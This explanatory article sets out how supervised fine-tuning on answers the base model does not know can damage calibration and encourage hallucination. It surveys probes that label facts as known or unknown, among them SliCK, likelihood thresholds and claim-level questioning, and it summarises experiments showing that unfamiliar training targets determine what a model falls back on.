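# Selecting fine-tuning data by what the model already knows, to preserve calibration

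## What calibration is and why imitation can damage it

A predictor is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A predictor can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, even if they use no information about that day's weather.

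A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. A calibrated model may still make many mistakes, but a user can tell from its confidence which answers to check.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of prompts, each paired with a target answer that the model learns to reproduce. The base model is the model before this fine-tuning. The targets usually come from a person or a stronger model, and may rely on knowledge that the base model lacks.

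### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers read a language model's confidence in three ways, which can disagree about the same answer.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to look up the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so one probability is enough. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer does not score low merely for being long. The score depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang tested this across five models and four sets of questions by keeping each answer fixed and changing only that text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt the model had been given when it wrote the answer.

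Token probability is also a poor measure of confidence when an answer can be worded in several ways, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them. Measuring agreement among samples avoids this problem. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples 50 responses to each question, groups those that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

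Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words. It may be a percentage or a phrase from a fixed scale. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigns them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Ordinary hedging also counts. An answer that begins "I think" conveys less confidence than the same answer without it, and a flat assertion conveys high confidence even without a number.

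### Expected calibration error and AUROC

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper on image and text classifiers, sets out the procedure. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

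ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the number of answers altogether.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6 confidence. In the first group, 45 answers are right, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. In the second group, 24 are right, so the accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

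Now suppose the model gave a confidence of 0.69 to each of the same 100 answers. Since 69 of them are right, its ECE is zero, but these identical scores can't help a user tell which 31 answers are wrong.

So we also need to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common choice is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and no separation, as with the constant 0.69, gives 0.5. The model that used 0.9 and 0.6 scores about 0.58, which is poor, but its miscalibrated numbers are still more informative than the calibrated constant.

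AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. Halving every confidence in the example raises the ECE from 0.09 to 0.30 but leaves the AUROC at 0.58. In real data, too, one measure can change without the other. When Kim and Kang changed the text in front of the answers, the token score's average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while its average ECE hardly changed (0.309 and 0.308).

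### Why next-token training tends towards calibration

In one sense, imitation promotes calibration. Pre-training and SFT both minimise cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text it should have predicted. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its favoured answer on each question in some class, but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from the favoured answers throughout that class would lower the loss. Training that has gone well should already have made such a simple improvement.

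Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in the sense of agreement among samples, exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Applying this result to real models is partly conjecture, because it assumes that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn and that the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it begins to write one. Their more than 650 experiments mostly support the conjecture. Pretrained models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly, but lost calibration on mathematics when they reasoned at length first.

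The argument applies to SFT, on questions like those in the training data, because SFT uses the same loss, but not to reinforcement learning or preference training, which use different losses. The theory also concerns loss on fresh questions, so it does not guarantee calibration in a model that has memorised a small fine-tuning set. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the version with SFT alone was better calibrated than the version that had gone on to preference training. This comparison covers only one model lineage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found instruction-tuned models worse calibrated than their pretrained counterparts.

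In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about pre-training with a shorter argument. It follows that a model with no knowledge can be calibrated, in their sense, by spreading its probability evenly over everything it might produce. It also follows that a model that never makes errors cannot be calibrated. Their example is a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know", which makes no false statements but whose probabilities no longer match the distribution of text it was supposed to learn. Reducing false statements and improving calibration are therefore different goals, and a change to the training data can achieve one without the other.

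### Gao's argument

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a 2021 forum post by the AI alignment researcher Leo Gao, is the classic account of how imitation can damage calibration. Behaviour cloning means training a model to assign the highest possible likelihood to an expert's demonstrations, and SFT on written answers is one example.

Gao's concern is that the demonstrator and the model know different things. If the demonstrator has more common sense than the model, she will rarely need to ask about everyday matters, and a model that imitates her will ask just as rarely, although it needs to ask more often. It must still produce what she would have produced, so the best it can do is guess the missing facts and act on them as she would, as confidently as if it knew them.

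By the law of total probability, P(x) = Σ P(x|h)P(h), where x is the demonstrator's output and h is the hidden information she had. The probability of an output is the probability that someone who had h would produce it, averaged over every possible h and weighted by how probable each h is. Drawing an output from this average is the same as drawing h at random, according to its probability, and then writing as if one had observed it.

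Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened. The people who wrote the targets looked up the dates, so they gave flat answers such as "The bridge opened in 1931." The model has only a rough idea, and gives 40% to 1931, 35% to 1932 and 25% to 1933. Its best imitation assigns those same probabilities to the flat sentences with each year. It gives no probability to "in the early 1930s, I think", because no one who had looked up the date would write that.

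Gao thought the worst feature of this failure was that nothing in the model's output would reveal it. Even if one tries to give the model everything the demonstrator knew, something will be missing, because so much information is implicit in ordinary exchanges. The problem can also occur when no information is missing. For example, a model that is worse than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely. A model that knows more than its demonstrator will make the opposite error and request facts it does not need. Gao considered this wasteful but less dangerous, and noted that one model could make both errors on different subjects.

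*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) works through a formal case in which a prize is in one of two boxes and a frog is in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert, but does not see where the prize is, opens each box half the time, which fairly reflects its ignorance. But in the records, whichever box the expert opened held the prize, so once the model has opened a box, it treats its own guess as evidence and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The correct probability is still one half. A language model that has just produced "1931" is in a similar position, and may write the rest of the paragraph as if "1931" were correct.

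### The argument reaches language models' training data

In an April 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning chat models by behaviour cloning could not by itself stop them from making false statements. The Decoder's account of the talk gives two examples. If the base model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, training it on that answer teaches it only to give answers it knows. If it has never encountered the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer without knowing. Ideally, then, target answers should match the model's own knowledge, but the people who write them usually cannot see what the model knows. Schulman also wanted examples in which the model expresses uncertainty or challenges a premise, with reinforcement learning to teach it when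 to do so.

Yoav Goldberg (2023), a natural language processing researcher, credited Schulman with the argument and explained it in detail. When a model is trained on an answer it does not know, it may memorise that one question and answer, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg also warned about the popular practice of training a small model on a large one's answers. Because the two know different facts, the small model would learn to make up answers when only the large one knew them, and to abstain on some questions it could have answered.

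These were arguments rather than measurements; the experiments on unknown facts came later. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the mechanism some direct support. Kim, Luo and colleagues had a model solve math problems with and without seeing the full solution, and counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". The average was 182.5 per response without the solution and 8.8 with it. Much of that drop reflects shorter responses, but even per token the rate fell by about two thirds. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, went from 54.8 to 51.0 after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2 after training on those written with the solution in view. In the second case, the model had copied the confidence of one that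 could see the answer. The study measured accuracy, though, so its bearing on calibration is indirect.

### Calibrated probabilities, overconfident words

Gao wrote that the behaviour-cloning objective does not encourage calibration, while Nakkiran and colleagues show that it does. Both can be right because they refer to different kinds of confidence.

In the bridge example, the model puts 40% on 1931. If the answers it gives 40% are right 40% of the time, its token probabilities are calibrated. Agreement among samples is calibrated too, since about 20 responses in 50 would give 1931. But each of the 50 responses states its date with no sign of doubt, so someone who reads only one can't see the spread across responses and will reasonably assume the model is sure. SFT on the answers of better-informed writers can therefore leave the probabilities calibrated and still produce badly overconfident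 wording.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) measured this mismatch in five GPT and Gemini models of the time. It compared how decisive each answer sounded with how closely 20 more samples agreed with it. Under an ordinary prompt, the models did not hedge, even when their samples conflicted. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on a scale where answering everything decisively scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1. Explicit requests to hedge raised the best score only to 0.70. These models had been through more than SFT, so the mismatch cannot be attributed to imitation alone.

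The missing information may still be present inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but that this estimate is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Users can judge the model's confidence only from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between a model's internal confidence and the confidence people read into its answers.

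Goldberg's case against SFT rested on the premise that nobody knows what the model knows. A data builder can try to find out by probing the base model and labelling the facts in the targets as known or unknown. She can then remove the examples that depend on unknown facts, rewrite their targets to contain only what the base model could have produced, or keep the questions and train the model to express uncertainty in reply. She can also leave the text unchanged and give less weight in training to the examples or tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. If the model must learn a new fact, she can teach it by some route other than question-and-answer targets.

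## Finding out what the base model knows

All of these options begin with a probe, a procedure that takes the base model and a fact and returns a label (known or unknown) or a score. Nobody has an independent record of what a model knows, so researchers can check a probe only indirectly. For example, if a probe labels a question unknown, the model should still get it wrong after fine-tuning on other questions.

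### Asking the same question many times

The most direct way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask it repeatedly and count the right answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure for this called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) and applies it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so each prompt begins with four solved questions of the same type. For example, a question about where a town is follows four solved questions about the locations of other places. The choice of examples can change the answer, so SliCK uses ten random sets of four.

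For each of the ten prompts, the model gives one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step. It also gives 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that allows some randomness but favours probable tokens. An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. These 170 runs place the question in one of four categories:

- HighlyKnown: all ten greedy answers are right.
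- MaybeKnown: some greedy answers are right, but not all.
- WeaklyKnown: no greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is right.

The first three categories count as known, on the view that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. Three invented questions show how the sorting works:

| Question | Greedy answers right (of 10) | Sampled answers right (of 160) | Category |
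|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded a famous carmaker? | 10 | 158 | HighlyKnown |
| Who founded a regional brewery? | 4 | 71 | MaybeKnown |
| Who founded a village theatre? | 0 | 2 | WeaklyKnown |

If the two right samples for the theatre had come out differently, that question would be Unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues sorted EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata, and found 24% HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. To check the labels, they fine-tuned the model on several training sets and tested each resulting model on questions about other people, places and things. When they stopped training at the best point, the models correctly answered at least 95% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 53–70% of the MaybeKnown, about 7–14% of the WeaklyKnown and under 2% of the Unknown. Even after much longer training, no model correctly answered more than 3.2% of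 the Unknown questions. The categories therefore reflect a real difference in what the model knows, at least for short factual questions and this one model. Sorting the whole dataset took more than 15 million runs.

### A cheaper score, and what counts as a match

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) introduces Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning, which uses a graded knowledge score to set each example's weight in training. The base model answers each question five times at a temperature of 0.7, with a new random set of three solved examples in the prompt each time. The score is the share of correct answers, so it ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

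The score depends on how one decides that an answer is right. Exact match rejects a correct answer in different words. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, accepts an answer whose overlap with the reference exceeds a cut-off. A second language model can also act as judge. The study compared all three with the verdicts of one human annotator on two datasets:

| Matching method | Agreement on HaluEval (general questions) | Agreement on MedQA (medical questions) |
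|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| ROUGE | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Model judge | 93.4% | 93.8% |

The ROUGE figures are somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the cut-off that agreed best with the annotator.

These differences have a large effect on the labels. On SciQ, a set of science questions, exact match scored 40% of the questions at 0, compared with 26% for ROUGE and 14% for the model judge. Most of the questions that exact match scored at 0 therefore had at least one answer that the judge accepted. Exact match does less harm in SliCK, where the answers are mostly short names. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong. The other ten were paraphrases, or were more or less specific than the reference.

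### Reading the likelihood of the target

Sampling is slow because the model has to write out every answer. A likelihood probe runs the target through the model once and reads off the probability the model gives it.

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) label an example known if its negative log-likelihood, −log p(target | question), is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, they have the model answer a small set of questions and record which answers are right. They then try a range of thresholds and keep the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones, giving equal weight to the two kinds of error.

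With Llama3-8B, this method classified about 99% of examples correctly on five multiple-choice datasets and 84% on two sets of open questions. These figures are weaker evidence of good agreement with SliCK than Wang and colleagues take them to be. They are averages over the course of fine-tuning, and the threshold is fitted to whether the model answers correctly at that moment, not to SliCK's labels for the original model. High accuracy is also easier to reach on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the correct letter nearly determines whether the model will choose it.

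Like any token probability, the score also depends on how the answer is worded. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the model briefly on the task's format. The AUROC for telling known from unknown examples then rose from 0.73 to 0.89 on one set of open questions and from 0.71 to 0.91 on the other. However, the labels then describe this slightly altered model instead of the base model.

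P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), depends less on wording. To probe a training example, one gives the model the question with the target as a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "True". In a preliminary comparison, Gekhman and colleagues set P(True) and SliCK to label the same share of test questions unknown. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered far more of the questions P(True) had labelled unknown than of those SliCK had, so SliCK's label was more reliable.

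### Scoring each claim in a long answer

A model may know seventeen of the twenty facts in a long answer, so a single score for the whole answer is a poor guide to any one fact. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) score each claim separately with claim-conditioned probability. Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) designed this measure for a model's own output, and Wu and colleagues apply it to targets written by people.

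A language model first splits the target into short claims. At each token of a claim, one takes the base model's most probable alternatives, and a separate classifier decides whether each alternative would keep the meaning, contradict it or do neither. The score for the token is

CCP(token) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

and the uncertainty of the claim is one minus the product of its token scores.

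Suppose the target reads "The bridge opened in 1931", and after "opened in" the model gives 30% to "1931", 20% to "1932" and 50% to "spring". The score excludes "spring" because it neither repeats nor contradicts the year, which leaves 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If every other token scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.4. The raw probability of 0.3 would understate how sure the model is of the year, because half of the probability went to a different way of continuing the sentence.

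Wu and colleagues label a claim unfamiliar if its uncertainty is above the 75th percentile for the dataset. This cut-off marks about a quarter of the claims as unfamiliar whether the model knows nearly all of them or hardly any. It picks out the claims that are less familiar than the rest, but doesn't measure how much of the dataset is unknown to the model.

The measure also depends on the text before the claim. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a problem defines a as 2 + 2 and b as a + 1, and an answer gives a = 3 and then b = 4. Both values are wrong, but the second may get a low uncertainty because it follows from the first. Wu and colleagues therefore restrict the measure to requests for information. Even there, earlier sentences in a target can make a later claim easy to predict. Kim and Kang found the same sensitivity to preceding text in token probabilities.

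### Turning claims into questions

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, avoid this dependence by taking each claim out of its context and asking the base model about it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A stronger model splits the target into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, each of which has to make sense on its own.
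3. The base model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers per claim.
4. The stronger model decides whether each answer entails the claim (implies that it is true), contradicts it or is unrelated.

A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions receive an entailing answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one. Requiring two questions guards against a question that gives away its own answer. Tolerating some contradictions allows for vague questions that have several correct answers.

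Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,467 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The targets contained 64,301 claims, of which 39,853 needed stored knowledge. Under the default rule, 79.4% of these counted as known to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The share fell to 53.6% when a claim needed three questions with two entailing answers each to count as known, and rose to 84.7% when contradictions were ignored.

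The stronger model cost $43.98, or a little over one cent per example. That figure excludes the cost of generating about 400,000 short answers with the base model. At the same rate, a million examples would cost nearly $13,000 and require more than 100 million answers from the base model.

### How probes go wrong

Sampling can miss a fact by chance. If the model gives the right answer with probability p each time, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. This is about 20% for 160 samples at p = 1% (0.99^160) and about 33% for five samples at p = 20% (0.8^5). A knowledge score of 0 from five samples can therefore mean that the fact was absent from the model's training data, or that the model gets the answer right one time in five.

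SliCK's samples are not fully independent, because 16 are drawn from each prompt and an unhelpful set of examples in the prompt can spoil all 16. This makes a miss more likely than the formula suggests. A low temperature also makes weak knowledge harder to detect. At a temperature of 0.5, sampling squares each token's probability and rescales the results. If a one-token answer has a probability of 10% and its only rival has 90%, the answer comes up only about 1.2% of the time.

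Taking many samples creates the opposite risk. If the model guesses an answer correctly 1% of the time, it has an 80% chance of doing so at least once in 160 samples, and SliCK counts a fact as known after one correct answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' training data, only 5% of questions asking which country a place is in were Unknown, against 53% of those asking where a person was born. Some of this difference probably comes from guessing, since there are few countries and a place's name often hints at the right one.

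Badly aimed questions cause another kind of error. One target that Becker and colleagues examined stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but answers to three of the questions named a wrong city. That was one more contradiction than allowed, so the claim was labelled unknown. A nearly identical claim passed because the answers to its questions happened to name the right city. Such cases seem to be a minority. Of the claims labelled unknown, 4.8% were supported by at least six of their ten answers.

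An overly strict entailment check may be a more common problem. For 19.2% of the claims labelled unknown, none of the ten answers contradicted the claim, but too few supported it. One such claim was that a large language model is trained to process and generate human language. Most of the answers described "language models" without the word "large", and the judge labelled them unrelated.

A model can also be confident in a false belief. When asked what share of the matter in the universe is dark matter, Qwen3-4B-Base answered 27% all ten times. That is roughly dark matter's share of all mass and energy; its share of matter is about 85%, which was the target answer. The probe correctly labelled the claim unknown, although the model was not unsure. A probe that measured only agreement among samples would have found complete confidence. If the target contains a mistake that the model also makes,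 the probe will label the mistake known. These probes test whether the model agrees with the target, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the targets.

When a model is sampled repeatedly on a question, consistent wrong answers are worse for calibration than scattered ones, which already show low confidence. Both cases fall into SliCK's Unknown category, and both get a knowledge score of 0. A data builder can separate them with little extra work by keeping the sampled answers and measuring how much they agree.

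### Facts the model stores but cannot recall

A model may also fail to answer a question even though the fact is encoded in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test for this by recreating the conditions under which the model probably learned the fact. They give it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, and have it complete the sentence or answer a question. If more than half of its eight responses to either task are right, they count the fact as encoded.

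Their standard for knowing a fact is stricter. Without seeing the passage, the model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half of the time. Two questions ask for one half of the fact and two ask for the other half. For example, one might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. Testing a frontier model cost about $500. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Small models, which many people fine-tune, had encoded far fewer. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, lacked 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version lacked 23%.

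Rephrasing the questions had no significant effect on overall results, though it may still change whether an individual fact is labeled as known. Reversing the questions did have a significant effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A probe that asks only "Where did Oasis play first?" may therefore label a fact as known even though the model can't recall it in the direction the target requires.

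Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored knowledge in the model's internal activations. They trained a simple classifier on these activations to judge whether an answer was correct, then used it to rank right and wrong answers to new questions. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the classifier correctly ranked 40% more pairs of right and wrong answers than P(True), the best score based on output probabilities.

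The same experiment shows that more sampling can't always find a stored fact. For 7.2% of the questions, the model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one. P(True) also ranked answers better than their likelihoods did, so these models could often recognise an answer that they were unlikely to produce. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, which may help to explain why P(True) did worse than SliCK at predicting which questions a fine-tuned model would fail.

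*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* treats a fact that the model can't produce as unknown, even though the model may have stored it. This is reasonable when the tuned model must produce the answer unaided, but it reduces coverage if the right training would have made the fact accessible. Calderon and colleagues suggest that post-training may improve recall, though they did not test this by fine-tuning. It is unclear whether training on a stored but inaccessible fact has the same effects as training on one the model never learned.

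Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall stored facts. In models built to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues cite concurrent work by Gekhman and colleagues (2026) that attributes such gains to the extra computation and to priming by related facts. A probe should therefore match how the tuned model will be used. If the model will reason before it answers, probing it without reasoning will understate what it knows.

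### Labels belong to one model at one time

The Gemma results show that a label made for one model may be wrong for another, even in the same family, so a dataset cleaned for one base model needs new labels before use with another.

The labels also go out of date as the model learns. If the model has memorised an initially unknown fact by the third pass through the data, a probe run at that point will label it as known. Wang and colleagues' method treats known and unknown examples differently at each training step, so they refit their threshold during training. Someone who removes or rewrites examples before training needs only the original labels.

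Studies define "known" differently. Suppose a model never gives the right answer with greedy decoding but gives it in 10% of samples. Gekhman and colleagues would call the fact known, while Calderon and colleagues would call it unknown. In their experiments on known and unknown data, Wang and colleagues use only HighlyKnown examples as known and only Unknown examples as unknown, so this fact would belong to neither group. These different cut-offs may partly explain results that seem to conflict.

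### Choosing a probe

Repeated sampling with several sets of few-shot examples is the best-supported way to test what the base model knows when answers are short. Exact match is good enough for grading names and dates, but more freely worded answers need a model judge. Five samples per question can give a rough ranking for weighting training examples. Deleting an example is harder to undo than weighting it, so deletion justifies more samples.

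For long answers, the most direct test is to ask the model separate questions about each claim, which is practical for a few thousand examples. Becker and colleagues consider their own pipeline too resource-intensive for routine use on large datasets. Claim-conditioned probability avoids the repeated questioning and suits larger sets of factual requests, provided the builder checks a sample of the labels and doesn't treat the 75th percentile as a measure of what the model knows.

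For very large datasets of short answers, a likelihood threshold is the practical option. A million examples would take 170 million runs with SliCK, but only a million passes with a likelihood probe. A builder could run SliCK on a thousand examples, set the threshold from those labels, and then use any remaining compute to sample answers for the examples closest to the threshold.

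## How unfamiliar training examples shape answers to unfamiliar questions

Schulman and Goldberg argued that training a model on answers it does not know teaches it to make things up. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a more exact hypothesis about what the model will make up, and tested it in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, first released in 2024.

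When a training question is familiar, the base model already links it to the right answer, and fine-tuning can build on that link. Without much of a link, the model can still lower its loss by learning what the targets of unfamiliar examples tend to look like and predicting the same thing for all of them. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and propose that the tuned model falls back on it whenever it is asked an unfamiliar question.

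The question "Who is Edith Wilson?" illustrates how unfamiliar fine-tuning examples shape a model's answers. If the target responses in those examples were long and detailed, the model gives a detailed biography that wrongly names Lyndon Johnson as her husband. If the target responses left out the unfamiliar details, the model answers only that she was a former first lady.

### The best guess that ignores the question

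The blind guess is the single distribution P that gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the target of example i, and L is the loss. The question does not appear in the formula, so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question.

SFT uses cross-entropy, which makes the guess easy to work out. Let q(y) be the share of unfamiliar examples whose target is y. The average loss of a guess P is then

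−Σ q(y) ln P(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ P)

H(q) is the entropy of the targets, −Σ q(y) ln q(y), and does not depend on the guess P. KL(q ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from q and is never negative. It is zero only when P equals q. The best guess is therefore q, the distribution of targets among the unfamiliar examples, which gives an average loss of H(q) per example.

For example, suppose the questions are multiple choice and the unfamiliar targets are spread evenly over A to D. The best guess is 25% for each letter, with a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, per example. If half of the targets are B and half are C, the best guess is 50% for each of those two, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

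| Guess | Average loss, targets even over A–D | Average loss, targets half B and half C |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on each letter | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 50% on B, 50% on C | infinite | 0.69 |
| 97% on B, 1% on each other letter | 3.46 | 2.32 |

The last row shows why a model that is guessing blindly would not guess confidently. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes giving 1% probability to a letter that is often the target. A model that had learned every individual answer would have a loss near zero, lower than any of these guesses achieves. The hypothesis therefore depends on the model failing to learn the unfamiliar answers individually.

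*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reported similar behaviour in image and text classifiers. As inputs became less like the training data, the classifiers' predictions moved towards the best constant prediction. For cross-entropy loss, this prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training set. Unusual inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's constant terms. In a fine-tuned language model, however, the fallback prediction reflects the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples rather than the whole training set.

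One exception among these networks was a model that estimated age from photographs. Its output moved away from the constant prediction when the researchers added speckled noise, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. A question about an unknown person with a familiar-sounding name might mislead a language model in a similar way.

### Changing the targets of unfamiliar multiple-choice questions

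Kang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 2 7B. The first used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. To score how unfamiliar a question was, they showed the base model a few solved examples and measured the negative log-likelihood it gave to the correct letter. They counted a training question as unfamiliar if the score was above 0.36, meaning the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. This definition is loose, because a model that gives the correct letter a 60% probability would normally choose it. They then balanced the training set so that half of the examples were unfamiliar.

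Two models differed only in the targets of their unfamiliar training examples. The first model's unfamiliar targets were spread evenly over A to D, while half of the second's were B and half were C. Both models had familiar targets spread evenly over the four letters.

On familiar test questions, both models gave more probability to the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% on each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each on B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D. These results closely match the derivation, and the experiment's design makes another cause unlikely.

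### Placing "I don't know" in trivia data

The second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. Here the unfamiliarity score was the number of wrong answers among 12 samples from the base model, and a question with more than six wrong answers counted as unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues compared three training sets:

| Training set | Familiar targets | Unfamiliar targets | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
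|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Correct answer | Correct answer | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions | Correct answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" at random | Correct answer or "I don't know" | Correct answer or "I don't know" | "I don't know" at about the same rate throughout |

The third set, the control, had the same number of "I don't know" targets as the second but placed them without regard to what the model knew. Of the two models trained on these sets, only the one trained on the second set learned to abstain selectively, so the number of abstentions in the data can't explain the difference.

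This result is another reason to probe the same model that will be fine-tuned. Labels made for a different model would put "I don't know" targets on some questions that the fine-tuned model could already answer, making the training set more like the random control. Several methods for teaching models to abstain rely on relabelling questions with "I don't know".

To abstain selectively, a model also needs some internal signal of what is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found a plausible candidate in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The researchers identified internal features in the base model that respond to known or unknown entities, such as people and films, then adjusted the same features in the chat model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter version made it refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player.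 Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example led the model to invent an answer. The signal may also come in degrees. According to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Gottesman and Geva (2024) could use a model's internal activations from before it began to answer to predict how accurately it would answer questions about an entity.

These experiments suggest that the base model already has a signal for how familiar a question is, and that fine-tuning can teach the model to give a particular reply when that signal indicates an unfamiliar question. The target answers in the unfamiliar training examples determine which reply it learns.

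### Reinforcement learning and long answers

The formula for the blind guess also applies to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and is trained on a reward instead of a target answer. The best guess is then the answer with the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. A random guess among four letters earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining if abstaining earns −3 and worse if it earns 0. As the hypothesis predicts, models trained with −3 for abstaining increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, while those trained with 0 increasingly abstained. The pattern held on MMLU and TriviaQA.

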